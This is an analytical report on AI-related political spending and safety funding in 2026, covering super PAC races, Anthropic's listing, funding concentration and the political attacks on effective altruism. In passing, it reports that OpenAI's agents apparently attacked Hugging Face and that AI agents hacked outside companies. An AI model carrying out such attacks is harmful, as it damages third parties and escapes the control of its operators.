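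On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%. Think Big had spent $8.3 million against him and Jobs and Democracy about $15 million for him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relays CNBC's count of federal filings. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge's (2026) analysis for the Intercept, puts the two networks' spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, about $2 million less than the total from CNBC's figures. The two counts may cover different committees or filings.

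Bores lost with almost twice as much outside money behind him as against him, so the race is weak evidence that AI money can pick a winner. The attacks could still have cost him the seat, because the contest was so close. According to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), on the eve of the vote, the heavy advertising had mainly made Bores better known.

Fairshake's strategy also aims to frighten politicians other than the one being attacked. A state legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of hostile advertising. But she also knows that the other side may spend more than that to defend her, which cryptocurrency's critics could not expect in 2024.

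Leading the Future lost support from two of its donors after its success. OpenAI employees objected strongly to Brockman's part in the group, and he cancelled his second $25 million. Conway, the only Democrat among its named donors, distanced himself in October and said he would not give again. Public First Action said it had raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, a period that included the primary. Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the spending against candidates like Bores.

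### The November results

Both networks spent less on the general election than on the primaries. Sledge calculated that 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Money can matter more in a primary, where voters cannot choose by party and often know little about the candidates. Sledge's interviewees gave another reason, that the industry had discovered how unpopular it was.

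Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First supported won seats, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who each wrote a major state AI law. Leading the Future supported 48 candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when the report appeared. In one of its most expensive efforts, it and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points.

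A group's success rate depends on which races it enters, so a rate of 85% isn't necessarily better than one of 59%. Suppose a super PAC supports 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 95% chance of winning, and eight in even contests. It can expect 40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42 winners out of 48 without changing any votes. Leading the Future had 41 winners, about as many as this hypothetical group, and many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

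*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that most of the money the two industries spent on competitive races went to losers. Its clearest example is Fairshake, which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Sherrod Brown of Ohio, whose defeat in 2024 had been Fairshake's proudest result, returned to the Senate after the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

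Neither side of the AI dispute dominated the races where the two met directly. Leading the Future got the result it wanted in Manhattan. In a Florida race, it supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz in his primary, while Defending Our Values spent nearly $1.6 million supporting the Republican Scott Singer in his. Moskowitz beat Singer in November. In Montana, American Mission supported the Republican Aaron Flint and the Guardrails Alliance opposed him, and Flint lost. The Guardrails Alliance also helped to unseat Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

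Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a Politico article by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, similarly described them as a rejection of Silicon Valley's donors. Both readings may overstate AI's role, since Democrats won nearly everywhere that year. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, but polls before the election found that few voters ranked AI among the issues that would decide their vote.

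Public opinion probably affected politicians more than either network did. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it spent the most on, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

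Leading the Future still has the easier task, because blocking a law takes fewer allies than winning over both houses and the president to pass one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, responded to the results by saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Ten friendly members of Congress may therefore help Public First less than its victory statement implied.

### Why the totals differ

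Published figures for AI election money in the autumn of 2026 ranged from about $34 million to more than $180 million, and they measure different things. The table also includes the sums that each network claimed or that reporters attributed to it after the election.

| Sum | Counted by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $48 million | Axios, in International Business Times | Spending on candidates by safety groups and individual donors, reported on 14 October |
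| $50.7 million | Sledge | Spending by both networks, in primaries only |
| About $34 million | CNBC, in UA.News | Leading the Future's spending on federal races to 20 October |
| About $39 million | CNBC, in UA.News | Safety groups' spending on federal races to 20 October |
| At least $54 million | NDTV Profit | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms |
| Over $63 million | Public First | Its own spending on the midterms |

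Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, their executives and their investors had given $180 million to super PACs and 501(c)(4)s by September, whether or not the groups had spent it. The Center treats Anthropic as part of the industry, although Anthropic's gifts could not be used for elections. Adding the $48 million to this total would count some dollars twice, once when a donor gave them and again when a group spent them.

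The $48 million and the $50.7 million also overlap, since both include Public First's spending in the primaries. Axios left out Leading the Future but included individuals' gifts to campaigns. Those gifts could explain why its total for the safety side is higher than CNBC's, which covers only groups' independent spending.

The networks' own totals are even higher. Some of the difference is late spending, and some is money that would not appear as a group's own advertising in a federal race, such as the $3 million Public First gave to a committee supporting Wiener. By any of these counts, the safety side spent about as much as its opponents or more. Leading the Future raised about $125 million, so it may have more left, and it says it will be active again in 2028.

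### What Anthropic's listing makes available

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* puts the company's value at around $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the shareholders who care about AI safety own shares worth far more than the movement has ever spent, though very little of that money is available yet.

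The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the pledge is worth $112 billion at the listing price, which implies a total stake of $140 billion, or an average of $20 billion each. The founders have not said that the money is for AI policy. Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan have talked about effective charity since they were students, and the movement they admire has always spent heavily on global health.

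Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued those shares at $100 billion by assuming the company was worth $2 trillion, but at the actual listing price they are worth about $75 billion. The fund will be a wholly owned Anthropic company, and Anthropic says the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving anywhere. If Anthropic uses the narrow definition of lobbying in US tax law, the fund could still pay a think tank to advise officials.

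Employees may matter more to policy groups than the fund does. Anthropic matched early employees' donations at three to one, so a gift of $1 million in shares could bring a charity $4 million. About half of the staff take part in donation matching, and the company has arrangements with providers of donor-advised funds. Donor-advised funds can give to FLI or a think tank but not to a super PAC, so employees who want to spend on elections have to sell shares and use what is left after tax.

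Employees could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that they must commit to each sale in advance, many of them 60 days ahead. The founders face tighter limits. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which goes through the prospectus, says they may transfer up to 29% of their holdings by about May 2027 and the rest by about November 2027. At the listing price, 29% would be worth roughly $41 billion.

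The new money therefore came too late for the 2026 elections, but donors should have it well before the 2028 elections. The table lists it separately from money already given.

| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | Given, but not for elections |
| Amodei's gift to a Public First super PAC | $1 million | Given, and free for use in elections |
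| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion at $83 a share | Planned, for purposes other than politics |
| Founders' 80% pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | Promised, with most shares locked until late 2027 |
| New US giving from AI wealth, all causes | About $40 billion a year | Projected, if Anthropic and OpenAI both list |

The $40 billion a year is a projection by Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving. It depends on two listings, only one of which has happened. If 1% of the money went to AI policy, that would be $400 million a year, about four times what CSET received from Open Philanthropy in total. Nobody knows whether the share will be 1%, or whether the donors will give at the rate Berger expects.

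### Whether scrutiny will depend on share prices

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming a "derivative" of their valuations, like a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Her example is Redwood Research, which analysed the Hugging Face attack. Redwood is funded largely by Coefficient Giving, whose future growth depends partly on fortunes made in AI.

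The example supports only part of the argument. Coefficient Giving's money still comes mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and Redwood could have done its analysis even if no AI company had ever gone public. The worry is more about what happens if groups grow several times larger with money from Anthropic shareholders.

One danger is instability. If a group gets half of its $10 million budget from people who give a fixed percentage of their Anthropic wealth each year, and the share price halves, the group loses $2.5 million. The harm depends on why the price fell. If AI turned out to be less powerful than investors hoped, there would be less to scrutinise and a smaller budget might be enough. If the price fell because of a serious accident, the group would lose income when officials wanted its advice.

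Donors can largely remove this danger by selling early. Once an employee has sold shares and put the cash in a donor-advised fund, Anthropic's value no longer affects the recipients. FLI lost part of Buterin's gift in 2022 because it was still holding volatile assets. Limits on sales will keep most of the founders' wealth exposed to changes in Anthropic's value until 2027.

The other danger is that donors will avoid groups whose proposals would hurt the company. If a rule cut Anthropic's value by 10%, a founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $2 billion, of which $1.6 billion would have gone to charity under the 80% pledge. He would personally lose the other $400 million. The pledge removes most of his selfish motive for opposing the rule, but it gives him a new reason to oppose it on behalf of the charities.

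As with Moskovitz, selling shares would not change a founder's opinion of Anthropic or end the founder's power there. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions and no claim on profits. They can give away nearly all their wealth and keep those votes. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors, which limits but does not end the founders' control.

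Public First campaigns for safeguards and for transparency from AI developers. Anthropic says it wants both, so the evidence so far is not a good test of independence from the company. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52% of registered voters supported a stricter measure, in which companies would pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules. A pause would cost Anthropic much more than disclosure would. If groups that depend on money from its staff campaigned for a pause and kept their funding, that would be strong evidence of their independence.

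### Whether to take the money

The best argument for accepting this money is that the other side will spend regardless of what the safety movement does. Leading the Future raised about $125 million in less than a year, and no donor without ties to AI offered to match it. A policy group that refuses money from Anthropic's staff would often be turning away the people most convinced that AI is dangerous, some of whom know from their own work what the systems can do. These donors may also care less about the share price than most investors do.

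In *The Flood*, Leicht agrees that political money could do a lot of good, for example by helping 2028 presidential candidates work out what to say about AI safety and encouraging a divided Congress to act. He fears that it will instead pour into the few advocacy groups and super PACs able to absorb it, most of which use the same tactics.

Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strongest state rules on advanced AI into federal law and given more money to the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws. Leicht thinks a safety group could reasonably have supported or opposed the bill. The leading groups rejected it outright, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has links to Public First, ran advertisements against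 Trahan. One advertisement ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht attributes this to the groups' earlier choices. They had decided that waiting would bring a better deal. They had also allied with child safety campaigners, unions and populists to protect state laws, and most of these allies would never give up those laws in exchange for rules on catastrophic risks. He considers each choice defensible. But if every safety group makes the same choices, a politician who wants a different compromise has no safety group to turn to, and may expect hostile advertisements for trying.

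He admits that he liked the bill, and that it would probably have failed anyway. More variety would also have a drawback, because opponents could pick the weakest proposal from any safety group and present it as a reasonable compromise. Still, the Senate's 60-vote threshold makes some agreement with sceptics necessary, and groups whose allies forbid such agreement will find it hard to reach. Leicht wants donors to help start new organisations before the money arrives. Berger has said that there is "a great deal of room" for other funders and that he does not expect Coefficient Giving to dominate.

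The case for refusing this money starts from the principle that an industry should not pay for the debate about its own regulation. The Campaign Legal Center applies this to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI's investors. It argues that a handful of companies and rich people drown out everyone else's concerns, and a group that wants strict rules contributes to this if it uses the same methods. FLI already refuses money from AI companies.

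Refusing this money also has practical advantages. Press reports often describe the two networks as weapons of rival companies, which encourages voters to see safety rules as a way for Anthropic to hurt OpenAI. Opponents already use the connection to Anthropic. When the company announced its fund, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official who leads a pro-Trump AI advocacy group, attacked the "insane beliefs" of people who work there. A safety group could ignore him if it had taken nothing from Anthropic, but would have to defend the company's staff if it depended on their donations.

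A rule against company money clearly covers Anthropic's $40 million, but it may not cover donations from an engineer who still works there, or from one who left, sold her shares and gave the cash to a fund she no longer controls. Refusing all three would give up most of the new money. Accepting the former engineer's money and publishing her name would keep much of the benefit and let officials judge the connection. They cannot do that with Public First Action's unnamed donors.

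## How concentrated the funding is, and the charge that it manufactures public fear

Public First Action can keep its donors' names private, but most of the large gifts to the AI safety movement are on the public record. Several people have tried to add them up, and the published totals range from about $500 million to more than $43 billion. The totals differ almost entirely because they count different things.

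### What the published totals count

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has spent years mapping the groups that campaign for strict AI regulation or a halt to development. In 2023 she noticed that two summaries of the field's funding, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, left out FLI's $665 million. In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

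She was right to include FLI, but losses soon reduced Buterin's $665 million gift to about $390 million. With that figure, the two summaries total about $890 million and $1.27 billion, so only the second supports her conclusion that the field had received "over $1 Billion".

Roytburg (2025) reports in the Fortune article *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt also called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest donor. This is true now but was not in 2023. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants on extreme AI risk at $330 million by then, and Buterin's single gift was larger even after the losses.

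Adding up the income of every group on a map also counts some money more than once. FLI recorded $665.9 million in gifts in 2021. Lightcone then recorded $162.6 million from FLI, the Future of Life Foundation recorded $25.0 million, and FLI recorded another $70.5 million when Lightcone sent some of the money back. These entries total $924 million, but nearly all of it comes from the same gift.

How much funding counts as AI safety is also a matter of judgement. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) put Open Philanthropy's funding for a "pipeline of talent" to fight rogue AI at nearly half a billion dollars, about 50% more than Campos and Schiff counted for all its work on extreme AI risk. The newspaper's description included YouTube channels, prize competitions, scholarships and a fellowship that could pay student leaders $80,000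 a year.

Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map totals $2.879 billion and attributes $2.034 billion of it to Coefficient Giving. Completed grants do not easily account for Coefficient Giving's share. An analysis cited in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* found $336 million in AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024, about 12% of what the foundation had given to all causes. That is barely more than Campos and Schiff's figure for 2023, so it probably leaves out some 2024 grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on an effective altruism forum in the summer of 2026, puts the foundation's AI safety giving at $400 million for 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026.

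Those three figures add up to $1.74 billion. A count could reach $2.034 billion only by including all of 2026, part of which was still to come in October, and about $300 million from missing grants or a wider definition of the subject. Such a total is a reasonable guide to the foundation's future influence, but a poor one to how much money had shaped opinion by the time anyone complained about it.

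### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published a far larger figure in *The $43 Billion Machine*. The total combines $5.9 billion that a network of donors had already given with $37.8 billion that they had promised, so about 86% of it is money that no charity had received.

The $5.9 billion includes the $3.9 billion total of all Coefficient Giving's grants, on any subject. AI safety accounts for roughly a fifth of that $3.9 billion, counting $400 million for 2025 and $336 million for earlier years. In July 2026 the foundation announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which spends its money on global health and poverty, according to the forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*. The Bull Moose Project also lists Reed Hastings of Netflix and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn among the main funders, though neither appears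 in the movement's own digest.

Most of the promised money is the Anthropic founders' pledge, which was worth $112 billion at November's listing price. Anyone who repeated the calculation that month would have put the total at $118 billion, even with no new donations.

The group is also inconsistent about political giving. Its summary puts the donors' combined political giving at more than $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats. In the press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti applies the same 99.8% to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. He also writes that the network spent the whole $6 billion on "Democrats and left-wing causes", although that total includes money for preventing malaria.

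The New York Post then reported the $611 million as the combined funding for candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations. The Pixel Envy post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the newspaper's account "deceptive even for them". The Post also quoted Nathan Leamer on the "huge ecosystem" behind AI doomerism. Leamer runs Build American AI, which the AI industry's political network funds.

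### The largest funder's share

The movement's digest is probably the most useful count, because it covers one subject and separates past funding from expected funding. Its compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses and warns that some money appears in two rows.

| What the count covers | Total | Largest funder | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants in 2025, from the digest | $541 million | Coefficient Giving, $400 million | 74% |
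| AI safety grants expected in 2026, from the digest | $1.79 billion | Coefficient Giving, $1 billion | 56% |
| Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 | $2.88 billion | Coefficient Giving, $2.03 billion | 71% |
| Bull Moose, money already given to all causes | $5.9 billion | Coefficient Giving, $3.9 billion | 66% |
| Bull Moose, with promises | $43.7 billion | Anthropic's founders, up to $37.8 billion | 86% |

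Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the funding under every definition except the last. The digest leaves out FLI, which gave away $26.7 million in 2025, but including it only lowers Coefficient Giving's share that year to 70%.

Economists can measure this kind of concentration by squaring each funder's share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. Four funders of equal size would give a result of 4. The result for the funders in the digest is 1.8 in 2025 and 2.7 in 2026. The 2025 funding was therefore about as concentrated as if it had come from two equal donors, although the digest lists far more.

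The expected improvement in 2026 comes mainly from two funders. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, may direct $350 million, an estimate that assumes the second half of the year matches the first. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million after giving nothing for AI safety in 2025. Anthropic has also committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in non-profits, and The Next Web points out that such money comes from "the same handful of companies". Decisions will be spread across more funders, but more of their money will depend on the industry.

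A small group can face questions about its independence even when its main funder is not the field's largest. SaferAI rates how well AI companies manage risk, and its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its methods, according to the essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which found no published policy on conflicts of interest. SaferAI has issued three downgrades, so it has not always been lenient. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* objects that readers of a drug trial would expect to be told if an early investor in the drug had paid for the trial, but nobody requires the same disclosure for AI.

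### Sacks's argument

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, drew on Weiss-Blatt's research to explain why Americans distrust AI. He blamed what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Set out in steps, the argument that Roytburg reports is roughly this:

1. A few billionaires from effective altruism have given more than $1 billion to groups concerned with existential risk from AI.
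2. That money has paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI.
3. In China 83% of people think that AI does more good than harm, while in the United States only 39% do.
4. No other difference between the two countries accounts for most of that gap.
5. Therefore the billionaires' money created much of America's distrust.

The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which Sacks did not state. One poll in two countries cannot show that opinion has changed in either. China's government also controls its news media, and Chinese and American workers may have different reasons to hope for or fear automation.

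The $1 billion figure is about right, but little of the money went on publicity. Open Philanthropy paid mostly for research, training and policy advice. FLI, the best-known campaigner, spent $26 million on all its work from 2021 to 2024, less than 3% of the total. Its $8 million advertising campaign began three months after Sacks wrote.

Some of the money did go to people who try to change minds. According to Wilcox (2026), in the opinion article *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which both Moskovitz's philanthropy and FLI support, has placed fellows at the Guardian and Fast Company. Another group advertises a chatbot that argues that AI might kill everyone, and reports on its website, AIGSI × AISGF, that the average user moved nearly halfway towards "Completely changed my mind". These are the group's own figures, from people who clicked on an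 advertisement and stayed to argue, so they are weak evidence about the average voter. But they make it hard to dismiss the idea of paid persuasion entirely.

Open Philanthropy told Fortune in reply that AI had "enormous potential" to speed up science and economic growth, and that leaders across the political spectrum agreed it also posed unprecedented risks. It said it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. The reply answers the accusation that the foundation is hostile to technology, but does not address Sacks's main claim, that its grantees changed public opinion.

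### Whether the fear followed the money

Older polls are a better test of the charge than the comparison with China. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in 2025.

More than a third of Americans were uneasy about AI before the large public campaigns began. The jump in concern in 2023 could be due to ChatGPT, which had just reached the public, or to FLI's pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which appeared in the same months. Concern then stayed level while funding grew. Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. If donations were manufacturing distrust, one would expect some rise in concern in those two years.

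Opinion moved again in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction, often putting them at 10% or 20%. According to Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year. That year included FLI's advertising campaign and the AI networks' spending in the primaries. Even after the jump, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

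Wilcox doubts that the reaction to Coxon was spontaneous, because a communications firm had sought interviews for him. A firm can help spread a story, but the attack on Hugging Face was real, and OpenAI itself reported that its agents had probably carried it out.

The industry's own spending also counts against Sacks's charge. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*, the backers of Leading the Future were putting in more than $100 million in 2025. That is about 17 times what FLI spent on media and outreach that year, and such comparisons leave out the advertising AI companies do for their products. If money could settle public opinion, the better-funded side should have done better, but in a national poll from the autumn of 2026 that Mowshowitz cites, nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. The comparison is imperfect because the industry's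 political network ran many advertisements on other subjects.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made another objection to Sacks in Fortune, saying that most people worried about cheating, bias and job losses, which "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". His point was stronger in 2025 than it is now. In Shor's polling from September 2026, 80% of voters thought widespread job losses likely, but 64% also thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Other parts of the backlash have little to do with fear of extinction. *Trump Jr says investors underestimated the AI backlash* (Stan, 2026) reports a remark the president's son made after voters backed limits on data centres in the midterms. People who live beside a data centre have their own reasons to object, whatever donors fund.

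Sacks's argument is stronger when applied to experts and politicians than to the public. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at an effective altruism conference, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously". He meant it as praise, but it is close to what Sacks alleges. Mowshowitz says that Representative Greg Casar became worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped fund for years. Donors supported a small group of specialists for two decades, and that group was ready when politicians started asking questions. The specialists probably also gave journalists much of the vocabulary for describing events that would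 have alarmed people anyway.

None of this shows whether the warnings are correct. Adelstein is right that rich people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". The funding does matter to anyone impressed by how many groups issue the same warning. Weiss-Blatt calls the ecosystem "inflated" and "a top down one". But her map contains hundreds of university laboratories, non-profits and blogs, which Adelstein thinks are too fragmented to be a machine. Still, thirty groups with one funder are weaker evidence of broad agreement than thirty groups that each persuaded a different funder.

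### Which risks count as serious

Scholars who study the present harms of AI are less concerned that donors frightened the public than that donors chose which dangers researchers and officials would work on. When FLI published its pause letter in 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter distracted from harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Critics in Politico's investigation of Washington later made a similar argument about Congress.

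Donations to universities offer some support for the charge that the funding manufactures public fear. Open Philanthropy gave two Stanford academics more than $1.5 million to start an initiative on existential risks. An Anchorage Daily News article describes wealthy donors recruiting elite students to put the fight against rogue AI ahead of other threats. A student choosing between studying biased algorithms and superintelligence could see that superintelligence offered fellowships, conferences and a career.

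Campos and Schiff explain why donors had so much influence on the field. When the first grants went out, there were no degree programmes in AI safety and few established experts, so funders had to back people without the usual signs of competence. Funders also paid for online courses, training programmes and research forums without formal peer review. Campos and Schiff write that it is "difficult to overstate" the importance of Open Philanthropy's money, which let the foundation express its "strategic preferences and ideology" in many ways. Terms that two early research institutes promoted, such as "alignment", are now common in policy documents and technical papers.

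In most academic subjects, a researcher rejected by one funder can apply to another with different tastes. AI safety had few other funders, and its grantmakers learned from people they had supported. A mistaken idea about which risks matter could therefore persist for a long time, even if everyone acted in good faith.

The evidence that present harms lost out in government is weaker. Campos and Schiff say that AI ethics, which studies bias, transparency and inequality, has had "unusual success" in getting policy attention, and that government AI strategies overwhelmingly include large sections on ethics. The first draft of the EU's AI Act concentrated on uses such as hiring, and FLI had to lobby to get general-purpose models covered.

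The money probably would not have gone to research on bias otherwise, either. Moskovitz's main alternatives to AI safety were global health and farm animal welfare. The criticism is stronger when it concerns attention and prestige, which are scarcer than grants in a university department or a Senate office. The two communities share some aims, including independent audits and protection against manipulation. FLI's recent alliances with unions and child safety campaigners suggest that they can work together when they choose to.

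### Subpoenas to critical non-profits

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI used subpoenas to demand funding information from several non-profits that had opposed its plans to restructure. They included the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, and Encode, the youth organisation that FLI helps to fund.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill. He accused the company of using Elon Musk's lawsuit against it to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had supported Musk's side in court, and that this raised a fair question about who was funding Encode. Encode said Musk was not funding it.

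The public record shows one indirect link between Musk and Encode. Musk gave money to FLI in 2015, and FLI gave money to Encode in 2024, but FLI had spent Musk's gift on research grants many years earlier. OpenAI had some reason to ask about funders in a case about a rival's motives, but messages about a state bill would have revealed very little about who funded Encode. Whether or not a small non-profit has anything to hide, it has to hire lawyers to answer such a demand.

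### The attacks of September 2026

A year later the pressure came from the Trump administration. Several AI company leaders, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, had called for slower development after AI agents hacked outside companies. Trump dismissed the danger of an AI takeover. "The whole thing is a hoax," he told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 14 September.

Trump's officials criticised the movement behind the warnings. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, said that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks repeated his phrase about an industrial complex and argued that its organisations wanted rules that would handicap the United States against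 China.

Funding was part of the case from the start. On 17 September the Washington Examiner published Crozier's (2026) investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The following week a memo attacking effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the memo was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House. He claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". He named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and he called the family tie between Anthropic's president and the former head of Open Philanthropy part of "The Anthropic knot".

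Trump's allies say they are defending American technology against an unelected group with unpopular values. One person close to the administration told Axios that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation" opposed to the president's agenda. Other sources told Axios that Amodei's politics and focus on safety made him an easy target. The quarrel with Anthropic also predated the memo. According to the Bull Moose Project, Trump had already barred federal agencies from using the company's products, the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic had sued.

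Anthropic's leaders say they do not belong to the movement. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and her brother has told interviewers he is not a member. These denials are accurate about labels but leave out connections to the movement. AFP's explainer in The Standard, *Effective Altruism*, describes Amodei's personal and professional circle as entwined with the movement and lists Sam Bankman-Fried among Anthropic's early investors. The memo also mentions Bankman-Fried, and it lists abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" among the movement's concerns without connecting any of them to Amodei.

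Moskovitz had stopped funding work on shrimp and digital minds, among other subjects, in 2024, partly because he feared that they would discredit the rest of his work. His withdrawal did not protect the movement from this attack, because the adviser did not have to show that anyone in AI policy had paid for such work. He needed only to know that some effective altruists cared about these subjects.

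Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". He thought the movement should explain itself better and saw the scrutiny as an opportunity. Others at the October conference in New York rejected the idea that the movement was a single organisation with a plan. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, said it was good that the movement had no leader, but that as a result "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

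The accusation changed after Anthropic's listing in November. Wilcox argued that the company had stoked fear for profit, because limits on chip exports and suspicion of open models would hurt its competitors. Mowshowitz had already answered this kind of claim by saying that AI companies, Anthropic especially, discourage employees from talking publicly about extinction, which they would hardly do if the warnings were marketing. His reply is a stronger defense of researchers like Coxon, who had to leave before speaking freely, than of Amodei, who warns of catastrophe in essays and before Congress and chooses which rules to recommend.
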